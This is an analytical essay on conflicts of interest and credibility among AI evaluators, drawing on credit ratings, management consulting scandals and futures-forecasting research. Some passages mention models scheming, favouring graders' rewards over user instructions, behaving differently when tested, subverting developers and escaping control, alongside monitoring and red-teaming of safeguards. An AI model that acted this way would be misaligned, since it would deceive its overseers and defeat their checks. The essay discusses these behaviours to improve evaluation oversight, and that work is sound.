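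Rules that tie capital requirements to ratings can also distort investor-paid ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which helps investors who want a high return without holding the extra capital that a risky bond requires. Investor-paid agencies also struggle to grow, partly because other investors can benefit from their work without paying. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, uses a model to show that this free-riding helps keep them from dominating the market, even if their ratings are more accurate.

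### What carries over to AI evaluation

The AI evaluation market looks more like the market for mortgage securities than the market for ordinary corporate bonds. It has a few very large clients, and evaluators judge complicated systems with methods that leave them much discretion. Developers can also run many public tests before an evaluator does, much as banks could run the agencies' software before asking for a rating. An evaluator can limit this problem by keeping some tests private and by recording any change to its planned scoring and the reason for it.

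Agencies could rate a company from its public accounts whether or not it paid. CDO ratings lacked this important protection because a bank could prevent a rating by withholding information about its CDO. Similarly, outsiders can test released AI models, but they need the developer's consent to examine unreleased models or internal safeguards. Dependence on clients is therefore likely to do the most damage where outsiders most need an evaluator.

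Rules that require an assessment create demand for assessments regardless of their quality. Illinois's SB 315 and the White House accord both call for an outside assessment, and a developer can satisfy either without wanting a thorough one. But neither yet sets a threshold quite like investment grade, where a slightly better rating immediately brings more buyers and lower borrowing costs. If governments or insurers later make a model's release or a company's premiums depend on a particular score, evaluators will face more pressure, and the people who rely on the score may have less reason to question it.

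The biggest difference is that bonds eventually default or get repaid. Suppose a rater puts the annual risk of default at 0.1% for each of 1,000 independent bonds when it is really 2%. About 20 will default in a year instead of one, and the mistake will be obvious. Now suppose an evaluator makes the same mistake about the risk of a catastrophe from each of 30 AI models. There is about a 55% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year, in which case the evaluator's record will look perfect. Less serious incidents could reveal the mistake sooner, but only if developers report them. Even with bonds, the evidence can arrive too late. Moody's had given most of its 45,000 AAA ratings on mortgage-related securities before defaults showed that many of them were unreliable.

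## Professional status without a licence: the record of management consulting

Management consultants advise organisations on how to run themselves, and clients can rarely tell whether the advice worked. Doctors and lawyers also sell services that customers can't easily judge, and they earned trust partly by organising themselves into licensed professions. Consultants, like AI evaluators, have no licence. They spent decades trying to become a licensed profession and never did, but their business grew enormously.

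### Four tests of a profession

Sociologists disagree about the exact definition, but an established profession such as law usually has four features. Its members share a body of knowledge that universities can teach and examine. An official body controls entry, so an unqualified person can't lawfully do the work or use the title. The profession can enforce its ethical rules, in the worst cases by ending a member's career. Members also owe a duty to people other than the client. For example, a lawyer must not mislead the court, even to win the client's case.

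Consulting's greatest weakness as a profession is its lack of control over who enters it. Muzio, Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out in *Failed Professionalization and Management Consultancy's Image Problem* (2024) that anyone in Britain can use the title of management consultant and practise as one. This also weakens enforcement, because an association can expel consultants but can't stop them from working.

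The result on knowledge is less clear. Consultants have plenty of methods, and business schools teach many of them, but each firm has its own versions. Much of what a client buys is the consultants' experience with similar problems at other companies, which is hard to examine.

Consultants also owe little duty to anyone but the client. Their reports are usually confidential, and the firm that wrote the ethical code also decides whether its staff have broken it. This matters less for consultants than it would for AI evaluators, because a client that wants flattering advice mostly harms itself.

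Demand for consultants still grew. Christopher McKenna, a historian at Oxford, reports in *The World's Newest Profession* that there was one consultant for every 100 managers in 1965 and one for every 13 in 1995. *Book review of "The world's newest profession"* repeats these figures.

### Titles that few consultants needed

Early consultants borrowed the standing of other professions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *True Tales of Consulting's Birth* (2006), James O. McKinsey's firm changed its letterhead in 1932 from "certified public accountants", a title that required a licence, to "accountants and engineers", although it employed no licensed engineers.

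American firms also formed a trade association, the Association of Consulting Management Engineers, which traces its founding to 1929. It gave its members a code of ethics, but firms did not need to join to do business. An institute for individual consultants followed in 1968 and created the title Certified Management Consultant (CMC). Candidates must show experience, supply client references and pass an assessment that covers ethics. Institutes in about 50 countries now award the title under an umbrella body, CMC-Global.

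CMC-Global has put the number of CMC holders at roughly 10,000 worldwide. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about a million management analysts, its term for consultants and similar in-house staff. Even if every CMC holder worked in the United States, they would make up only about 1% of the occupation there.

The international standard for consulting, ISO 20700, dates from 2017. It describes how a consultant and client should agree on a project, carry it out and close it. But it contains guidelines rather than requirements, so consultants declare for themselves that they follow it. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, also currently relies on self-reporting.

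Britain came closest to creating a real profession. An association of consulting firms formed in the 1950s and an institute for individual consultants in the 1960s, and both began with strict rules. Muzio and colleagues trace how they relaxed them:

| | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the institute | A mandatory exam, introduced in the 1970s | No exam from the 1980s; later, an award based on competence at work |
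| Who awards the qualification | The institute | By the 2000s, firms could award it to their own staff |
| Advertising by firms | Restricted by the association's code | Allowed from the 1990s |
| Advice to clients | Independent | Objective, from the 1990s |

The last change gave up something that outsiders can partly check, because an independent adviser has no ties that might influence the advice, while an objective adviser may have any number of ties and simply promises to be fair. Many of the new member firms were accounting or computer companies with other services to sell, and they would have found the old wording hard to accept.

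### Why the firm's name replaced the certificate

One explanation is that consulting knowledge is too varied and changes too fast for anyone to certify it. This can't fully explain it, because the British institute wrote a standard body of knowledge and examined candidates on it. In *Professions, Organizations and the State* (2011), Muzio, Kirkpatrick and Matthias Kipping give more weight to the large consulting firms and to government. The firms had little place in older theories. *Professions and organizations* (Muzio and Kirkpatrick, 2011) cites one that named four groups as shaping a profession (its members, its users, the state and universities) but included little about employers.

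In consulting, employers probably mattered most. Large firms supported the British associations at first because the associations made a new trade look respectable. As the firms became better known, they needed this help less and found the rules restrictive. PA, the country's largest consulting firm, temporarily left the association in the 1970s in a dispute over advertising. McKinsey never joined, though the association tried to recruit it. Both firms could carry on working without membership, so the association risked losing members if it enforced its rules.

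The government didn't step in either. In the 1990s the Privy Council, which advises on royal charters, turned down the institute's application for one. By then British governments were more interested in dismantling professional monopolies than in creating them. The institute's successor got a charter in 2017, but the charter gave it no power over who could practise.

Consulting firms offered their own names as the guarantee of quality. *The World's Newest Profession* describes how consulting became professional within firms such as McKinsey and Booz Allen Hamilton, not among solo practitioners. McKenna said in an interview for Consulting magazine's *The Bookshelf* (2006) that "the corporation is professional, not the individual".

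Not everyone regards this as a failure. In *Towards corporate professionalization*, Muzio, Hodgson and colleagues (2011) dispute the assumption that newer occupations can't or won't professionalise. They see a different kind of profession emerging, in which firms can be members and people qualify by showing competence, and they suggest this could be the basis for a new understanding of professionalism.

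The newer model suits a company that hires consultants often and can remember who served it well. A famous firm has good reason to keep such a client happy. But its reputation does much less to protect people outside the deal, who may not know the firm was involved. Muzio and colleagues conclude that consulting's associations became too dependent on large firms to impose minimum standards on them. They call this conclusion tentative, and note that law and accountancy have had serious scandals too.

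### Separate teams and information barriers

Large consulting firms often work for competing companies, or for both a company and its regulator. They usually manage the conflict with information barriers, which means assigning separate teams and restricting access to each client's files. They may also make consultants wait before working for a client's competitor. Confidentiality agreements cover what the consultants have already learned.

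These measures can stop information from moving between teams, but they don't change the firm's interest in keeping both clients. They also depend on senior people, who often oversee several teams at once. In 2021 an investment company owned by McKinsey paid $18 million to settle an SEC case. Some of the McKinsey partners who oversaw the company's investments also had access to confidential information about consulting clients. The SEC found that the controls against misuse of this information were inadequate, but did not allege that anyone had traded on it.

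**McKinsey, Purdue and the drug regulator.** McKinsey advised Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, from 2004 to 2019. For much of that time it also advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States. *The Firm and the FDA*, a US House committee staff report published in April 2022, investigated the overlap and found that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related topics, some at the same time. The FDA had awarded McKinsey more than $140 million in contracts since 2008.

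Separate teams could hardly protect the FDA when the same people served both it and Purdue. Confidentiality also hurt the FDA, because consultants ordinarily don't tell one client who the others are. The committee found that McKinsey had not disclosed the conflict to the FDA but had mentioned its FDA work when seeking business from Purdue. McKinsey replied that it had advised the FDA on administration and never on particular drugs. That may well be true, but a regulator would still want to know that its advisers were also helping a company it regulated.

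In 2021 McKinsey agreed to pay about $573 million to settle claims by almost all American states over its opioid work. In December 2024 it agreed to pay a further $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations. Prosecutors will drop the criminal charge if McKinsey complies with the agreement for five years. The civil settlement also resolved the government's allegation that McKinsey had failed to tell the FDA about its conflicts of interest. A former senior partner, Martin Elling, pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying records and was sentenced to six months in prison in 2025.

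**PwC and Australia's tax plans.** PwC Australia, a Big Four accounting firm, advised the government on tax law and companies on how to pay less tax. Its head of international tax, Peter Collins, took part in Treasury consultations on new rules against tax avoidance by multinationals. He signed confidentiality agreements but shared the government's plans with colleagues, and PwC used the plans to sell advice on responding to the rules. The initial fees were about A$2.5 million, according to internal emails.

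Australia's Tax Practitioners Board, which registers tax advisers, announced in January 2023 that it had barred Collins for two years and ordered PwC to improve its training on conflicts of interest. The scandal grew in May, when the Senate published the emails, which showed how widely the information had spread. PwC's chief executive resigned, and the firm sold its government consulting business, which had brought in about a fifth of its revenue, for one Australian dollar. A Senate committee called the affair "a calculated breach of trust" in the title of its June report.

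Parliament later raised the maximum penalty for firms that promote tax avoidance schemes from A$7.8 million to about A$780 million. Police opened an investigation in 2023. In July 2025 the Department of Finance allowed PwC to seek federal government work again.

The two cases show that a licence can let a regulator bar someone from licensed work without first proving a crime. A regulator could do this to Collins because he was a registered tax agent, but no equivalent body could bar McKinsey's consultants from consulting. Collins's registration did not prevent the leak, however, and the first penalties were mild. Much heavier consequences came only after the Senate published the emails, and they came because the government was an important customer that could take its business elsewhere.

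### What consultants can achieve

The strongest evidence that consulting can work comes from a randomised trial in India. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) studied 17 cotton-weaving companies near Mumbai. A large international consulting firm spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 of their factories. It then spent four more months helping 14 of those factories adopt better practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines regularly and tracking stock. The other six served as the comparison group.

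Productivity at the factories that received the full programme rose by 17% in the first year. About eight years later, those factories had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more of them than the comparison group did.

The factory owners paid nothing for the consultants. Research funders, including the World Bank, covered the cost, which would have been about $250,000 per factory at market rates. The researchers also chose the consulting firm and decided in advance how to judge the results. Consultants would not have earned a larger fee by telling owners what they wanted to hear, and factory records would have shown that output had not improved. The trial therefore shows that good consultants can raise productivity, but not that companies usually hire good ones or get honest advice when they pay for it themselves.

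The trial was small, and the consulting firm helped collect the data on its own results. Still, it is a good reason not to treat every service that outsiders sell to a company as a threat to the public. An outside specialist may make an AI company safer by helping to fix its systems. The difficulty comes when the same specialist then has to tell the public whether those systems are safe.

### AI evaluators with something else to sell

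Apollo Research evaluates AI models and also sells a product. In January it said it was leaving the charity that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It argued that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors to build tools that make AI agents safer, starting with monitoring.

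The main tool, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write software. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* describes it as already deployed across many organisations. *The case for AGI safety products* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) suggests that some products can both make money and speed up safety work, for example by giving AI companies' own safety teams better tools. It also concedes that much important safety research is a poor fit for a for-profit company.

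Apollo has taken several steps to separate its mission from its commercial interests. The product team is separate, and philanthropy still pays for the company's governance work and some of its research. One of the three board seats belongs to a "mission director" who is independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo is the first person to hold that seat.

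However, Apollo Research's published conflict-of-interest rules do not mention product sales. Apollo has said it will first offer its products to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", a description that fits the developers it evaluates. If one of them became a major Watcher customer, Apollo would probably fail the AI Evaluator Forum's test, which rules out other significant business with a company it evaluates. As at McKinsey, the separation also does not extend to the top of the organisation. Apollo Research's website lists its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under "Monitoring & Product", while someone else heads research.

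Under the honesty condition from the discussion of catering, such sales could raise the chance of exposure needed to keep an evaluator honest. Suppose a client is 50% likely to leave after a bad report. If that client's evaluation fees make up 5% of the evaluator's income, self-interest keeps the evaluator honest as long as the chance of exposure is at least 2.5%. If the client also buys tools worth another 25% of the evaluator's income, the chance of exposure has to be at least 15%. Even behind a perfect information barrier, the evaluation team could still know who the company's largest customers were.

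A product could also bias Apollo against a developer, because a company that sells its own monitoring tool might gain from a report that a developer's monitoring is weak. According to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, Apollo attacked an automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in September 2026 to find the reviewer's weaknesses, and has since been helping OpenAI fix them. This work benefits OpenAI, and nothing indicates that Apollo exaggerated what it found.

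The repairs create another problem, which auditors call self-review. Apollo's current assessment at OpenAI covers whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers. If the assessment later included a monitor that Apollo had helped repair, Apollo would be assessing its own work. Joint research raises a milder version of the same concern. Apollo and OpenAI had already jointly tested training methods designed to prevent models from scheming, and Apollo is now due to judge whether OpenAI's training encouraged subversion.

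But the joint research has produced unwelcome results. One project found that, during training, models could increasingly favour what their grader seemed to reward over users' instructions. A partner who only wanted to please OpenAI would have been reluctant to publish that. The research also gave Apollo knowledge of OpenAI's training that a newcomer would lack. The simplest remedy is to assign the assessment to people who took no part in the research or the repairs, although this may be difficult for an organisation of Apollo's size.

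Goodfire has a closer commercial connection to OpenAI. It develops interpretability tools, which analyse what happens inside a model, and will use its own platform for its work at OpenAI. It describes safety as fundamental to its mission and presents auditing as one of the most promising uses of its technology, so it sees its products and its safety work as largely the same thing. That is reasonable for a toolmaker, but it means the two can hardly be separated. Goodfire, too, is a public benefit corporation, but that status doesn't stop a company from assessing its own customers.

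OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good if it didn't sell. This counts in its favour, but the prospect of a sale at that price could influence an evaluator far more than an ordinary fee. Rules that cover only current payments and ownership would miss this influence.

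The conflict of interest matters less if everyone treats Goodfire's work as ordinary consulting for OpenAI's researchers, who have good reason to want accurate answers. The work would mislead the public only if OpenAI cited it as an independent check.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a sensible test for such cases from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff should write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether an outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Most outsiders would probably accept past joint research if the evaluator disclosed it. They would be less forgiving if the evaluator had repaired the system it was judging or had recently discussed a sale to the company.

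### Would a credential for evaluators do better?

A voluntary credential for AI evaluators would have some advantages over the consultants' title. Members of the public who read a report on an unreleased model can't check much about the evaluator who wrote it, whereas a consultant's client can ask other companies about the firm. The few companies that need evaluators are under pressure to show that they chose credible ones. A respected credential could also supply the definition of independence that the White House accord lacks. Many evaluators already see their work as a duty to the public, more than consultants ever did.

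Financial incentives may discourage the evaluators with the largest conflicts of interest from seeking a strict voluntary credential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator makes a yearly profit of $1 million from assessments and $3 million from selling tools to the same developers. A credential that banned those sales would have to bring in more than $3 million of extra profit a year to be financially worthwhile. A charity with no tools to sell would give up nothing. The credential would therefore attract mostly evaluators who already meet its rules. If the rules were lenient enough to attract everyone, readers would learn very little from it.

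If developers or the law accepted only evaluators with the strict credential, the toolmaker would probably give up assessments and keep selling tools. Developers would have one fewer evaluator, which is a real drawback while there are so few. But they could still buy the tools, and the public would not have to rely on a verdict from someone with so much to lose. American law similarly bars financial auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

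Large firms could weaken a credential for AI evaluators as they weakened the one for consultants. Accenture, which is evaluating Anthropic's models from the inside, is already well known and may see little need for a new association's approval. Rival credentials would add to the problem, because each association would have a reason to relax its rules to attract members. Muzio and colleagues describe such a race to the bottom between Britain's two consulting bodies.

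The issuer would also have to be credible. Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators cannot simply declare themselves independent, and that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members share staff, board members and philanthropic funders. For example, a former METR executive who now sits on its board was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities behind an oil industry watchdog. The comparison is a little unfair to organisations that have published unwelcome findings about AI companies. But an association that certifies its own members would have trouble answering the objection, especially if it never refused or expelled anyone.

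A voluntary credential would therefore probably end up much like the CMC, respected by its holders but unnecessary for getting work. It would be more likely to matter if developers' contracts, insurers or laws like Illinois's SB 315 required it, and if the issuer could withdraw it publicly. Britain's consulting firms supported strict rules while they still needed respectability and lost interest once they were well known. Most AI evaluators still need respectability, so strict rules will probably be easier to agree on now than in a few years.

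## Rigour when outcomes come late: the record of futures studies

Practitioners of futures studies call themselves futurists and often call their work foresight. They ask which futures are possible, probable and preferable. A car maker may hire them to explore how people will travel in 20 years, or a government may hire them to explore how a new technology could affect employment. According to the Association of Professional Futurists' *FAQs*, futurists work in corporations, consultancies, education, non-profits and governments.

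Clients of futures studies pay for the work and use it long before anyone can tell whether it was right. If a company commissions a study of the next 20 years, the manager who ordered it will probably have left by the time anyone can check it against what happened. Some claims by AI evaluators take as long to test, but others take only months. Futurists and their critics have dealt with the delay in two ways, by judging how well futurists do the work and by scoring their predictions.

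### From nuclear strategy to company planning

Much of the field began at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, its researchers asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that the highest answer was at first about 100 times the lowest, but only about three times after five questionnaires. This exercise was the first use of the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer (1963) made public in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Olaf Helmer co-founded the Institute for the Future in 1968.

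Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and later turned to long-range forecasting. He helped establish the scenario, a step-by-step account of how a situation might develop and where people could change its course. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the best-known works of futures studies.

Companies soon took up these methods. TRW, an American engineering company, asked 27 of its technologists which technical developments might affect its products over the next 20 years, and gave its planners a list of about 400 developments with expected dates. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell worked on scenarios that included a sharp rise in the oil price. The oil crisis of 1973 made scenario planning famous. But one well-known success is weak evidence for a method, because few people remember the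 scenarios that turned out wrong.

### How Delphi works

Delphi replaces a committee meeting with a series of questionnaires. Brown illustrates it with a simplified version of a question from a 1964 RAND study, what the world's population would be in 2000:

1. Each expert writes down an estimate privately and rates their own competence on the question from 1 (highest) to 4.
2. The organisers send everyone the median estimate and the range that covers the middle half of the answers. The experts can revise their estimates, and they give their reasons.
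3. The organisers circulate the new figures with a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates. The experts explain which arguments they find unconvincing.
4. The organisers summarise these criticisms, and the experts give their final estimates. The median becomes the group's answer.

The experts don't learn who gave which answer, so a forceful or senior person can't dominate as easily as in a meeting, and nobody has to defend an earlier answer to save face. With the same procedure, a junior member of an AI evaluation team could rate a risk as high without openly contradicting a manager who wants to keep the client.

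Delphi usually brings experts' estimates closer together, as Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, but estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose five experts estimate 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and each then moves halfway towards the median. The new estimates are 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7. The spread has halved but the median is still 6, so if the right answer is 9, the group looks more certain even though its median is no closer.

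The early tests gave mixed results. In 1964 RAND staff answered almanac-style factual questions. The group that received feedback between rounds reached closer agreement than a control group that did not, but by the second round its answers were no more accurate. In another test, graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators for early 1966, and those who used Delphi were more accurate than those who used ordinary business forecasting methods. Brown reports the population study's estimates that the death rate would fall to between 10 and 17 per 1,000 people and the birth rate to between 15 and 26. In 2000 the birth rate was within its estimated range, at about 22, but the death rate was below its range, at about 9.

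RAND later published a severe criticism of Delphi, which it had invented. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) compared the method with the usual standards for experiments and questionnaires and called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman wanted researchers to stop using it until experiments had established its principles, except perhaps as an informal way to generate ideas.

### Standards for doing the work well

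In a 1999 article, the futurist Richard Slaughter called for professional standards in futures studies. His central argument, quoted in Hines (2021), *Guiding foresight into the future*, was that quality is "perhaps more essential" in this field than in many others because the subject itself is so problematic. This makes sense, since a client who can't check the result has little to judge except the method. Slaughter also hoped that rigorous standards would change the popular view of futurists as crystal-ball gazers.

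The Association of Professional Futurists, founded in 2002, tried to define what a competent futurist should be able to do. Hines, Gary and colleagues (2017), in *Building Foresight Capacity*, describe how it went about this. The work grew out of a task force of 23 futurists from four continents, and a smaller team followed a procedure from the US Department of Labor. After eight versions, the team settled on six core competencies:

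- framing, or defining the question;
- scanning, or looking for signs of change;
- futuring, or describing the most likely future and some alternatives;
- visioning, or choosing a preferred future;
- designing, or making prototypes that help achieve it;
- adapting, or helping an organisation respond.

Futurists can rate themselves on each competency from one to ten, ideally with comments from a colleague or client, and then decide what to improve. This is useful for training. But a futurist could get full marks for futuring even if none of the "most likely" futures happened, because the rating doesn't depend on checking whether they did.

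The association has also been slow to create anything it could enforce. The task force planned a team to work on qualifying credentials, but the team never formed. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that the field, much like management consulting, is "not yet a profession in any formal sense". The Association of Professional Futurists' *Code of Ethics* (2025) was published before the board had formally adopted it, and a planned ethics council would advise members without enforcing the code.

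Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller (2015), in *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research*, looked at the quality of the results as well as the futurist's skills. They noted that people in the field did not even agree on the criteria for judging a study. They call everything a project finds about possible futures a "futures map" and propose six ways to compare two maps made for the same client. Other things being equal, the better map:

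1. includes more futures that might matter to the client;
2. does better at identifying the most important ones;
3. has scenarios that fit more of the relevant facts;
4. explains more facts per scenario;
5. makes sense to more of the people who are meant to use it;
6. gives those people a better understanding.

Kuusi and colleagues acknowledge that the first and fourth criteria conflict, since one favours more scenarios and the other favours fewer.

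A reviewer using these criteria could catch some serious faults years before the outcome is known. Kuusi and colleagues do not count a study as futures research if it collects only the facts pointing towards one future. A reviewer of an AI risk assessment could similarly object that it covered misuse by customers but ignored theft of the model.

The criteria are much less useful for catching a wrong probability. Suppose two teams study the same evidence and describe the same four scenarios equally clearly, but one puts the chance of a serious accident at 5% and the other at 40%. Both teams could do equally well on all six criteria, even though a client would act very differently on each team's advice.

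The criteria also give the client a lot of influence, because a future counts as relevant if it matters to the client. Kuusi and colleagues try to limit this influence by referring to interests that the client will not later regret. But a client can't know in advance what it will regret, and an AI developer may never regret a risk that falls on other people.

### The Brier score

Scoring a forecast requires a clear question, a stated probability and a date for checking the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score. For one yes-or-no forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

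Suppose one evaluator gives a 5% chance that a model will do a certain dangerous task unaided within a year, and another gives 40%. If the model does the task, the first scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and the second 0.60², or 0.36. If it does not, the first scores 0.0025 and the second 0.16.

Under this rule, a forecaster cannot expect to gain by shading the truth. If an evaluator believes that the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

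q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. An evaluator who believes the probability is 40% and reports 40% expects a score of 0.24. Reporting 5% to please a client raises the expected score to about 0.36, which is worse. The evaluator has to weigh this damage to their record against the client's goodwill, at least if future clients or regulators look at the record.

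A single outcome proves little, however. If the model never does the dangerous task, an evaluator who gave it a 5% chance of doing so scores better than one who said 40%, even if 40% was the better estimate at the time. A fair comparison needs many forecasts, preferably on the same questions, because a forecaster can score very well by answering only easy ones.

### What happened when researchers kept score

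The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the "moral seduction" of auditors, began asking experts for political and economic forecasts in the 1980s. By 2003, 284 experts had given more than 80,000 probability estimates. Each question had a fixed set of possible answers, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget. A random guess would be right a third of the time on such a question, so Tetlock could compare the experts with chance. They did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple extrapolation from past trends. Experts whom the media often consulted were, if anything, less accurate than the others.

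Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that this study's published "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years, and that accuracy fell less over time than popular accounts suggest. These results don't prove that nobody can see more than five years ahead, though people sometimes cite the study as proof of this.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to national borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) concludes that decision-makers should have preferred the specialists' forecasts on nuclear weapons, whatever level of risk they required before acting. Some skill at long-range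 forecasting is therefore possible, but expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee it.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which teams forecast world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the official control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the researchers' finding that the best forecasters had benefited from probability training and collaborative teams, and had spent more time updating their forecasts. A competency model can list such habits as good practice, but scores are needed to show that people who follow them forecast more accurately. Most of the project's questions covered only one to six months, which limits what the project can teach about the distant future but is about the time between two AI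 model releases.

Forecasts about AI have often been too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by mid-2022, but the best model reached about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, still underestimated progress. Checking forecasts against outcomes can expose a mistake that a whole field shares, whereas Delphi would probably turn that mistake into a confident consensus.

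A larger tournament in 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, all of them short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The forecasts of human extinction have not been scored.

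### Why so few long-range forecasts can be scored

In 2019 Muehlhauser, who worked for the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more but found few. Some forecasts were precise enough to check, such as one from 1972 that put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't define reliable. Another forecast, of a central data store with "wide access", could have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

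Precise forecasts had other problems. Reliable data were sometimes missing when the forecast date arrived. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline for judging whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make. Futurists have little reason to make their claims checkable if they don't expect anyone to check them, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had gone back to check the forecasts.

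*The Year 2000* is a partial exception, because it listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. In 2002 Richard Albright published the ratings of eight experts, who judged about 45 of the 100 forecasts accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst. Muehlhauser (2016) discusses these results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he admits that the wording is ambiguous and that nobody had asked other experts the same questions in 1967.

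### The futurists' reply

Many futurists would say that such scoring misunderstands their work. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. A scenario is meant to make clients consider possibilities they would otherwise ignore, and clients may then act to prevent what it describes. Kuusi and colleagues quote the futurist Theodore Gordon: "There is a future without action, and a different one with it". Kuusi and colleagues value "what if" questions at least as much for the new questions they raise as for the answers. If futurists expected every scenario to be scored, they might stick to safe ones.

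This is a good defence of exploratory work. An AI evaluator who lists 30 ways a model might escape human control should not be rated lower because 29 of them never happen. But a futurist who claims to widen clients' thinking could test that claim, for instance by comparing the options managers consider with and without scenarios.

The defence fails once a futurist calls an outcome likely or unlikely, as Kahn and Wiener did with their 100 innovations. A developer that releases a model because an evaluator called its risk low is relying on a probability, even if the evaluator gave no number.

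### Registering AI evaluation claims in advance

An evaluator could register a forecast by giving an outside body the exact claim, its probability, a deadline and the rule for deciding whether the claim came true, before anyone knows the outcome. The body could keep confidential claims sealed until an agreed date. It would also have to publish every registered forecast at its deadline, or the evaluator could show only the successes. Registration doesn't require evaluators to agree on methods, so they could start even if their science is still too young for certification.

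Many ordinary evaluation claims could be put in this form. The numbers here are invented:

| Usual claim | A version that someone could score | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are robust | 10% chance that a red team with 200 hours gets the model to complete any of 20 listed dangerous requests | An outside red team |
| The model cannot do AI research unaided | 5% chance that a team with twice the testing budget gets it through half of a fixed set of research tasks | A second evaluator |
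| Monitoring would catch misbehaviour | 90% chance that monitors flag at least 95 of 100 attacks planted without warning | An embedded evaluator |
| A serious incident is unlikely | 15% chance of an incident above a defined severity within six months | Someone with access to the company's incident log |

Writing claims this precisely takes work. Apollo Research is to assess whether OpenAI's monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion, but "could detect" might mean detecting it half the time or nearly always. If a precise definition is impossible, the evaluator can name a judge in advance to decide the result, though Muehlhauser warns that this is often too expensive. A developer may also prefer a vague claim because nobody can prove it false.

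Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to score, because a year without one is only weak evidence that an evaluator's low estimate was right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking accuracy on intermediate questions whose answers become known. For AI evaluators, these could cover near misses, failed safeguards or the first steps of a dangerous task. Accuracy on such questions would be useful evidence, but it may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophes.

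Models that behave differently when they detect a test create another difficulty. If the evaluator's forecast is scored against a second test, the model may behave well in both tests, and the evaluator gets a good score for a wrong conclusion. Records of ordinary use would be a better check. The evaluator could forecast, for example, how often deception will appear in a random sample of those records. But the developer holds the records, so the evaluator would depend on the client for the data needed to score the forecast as well as for access.

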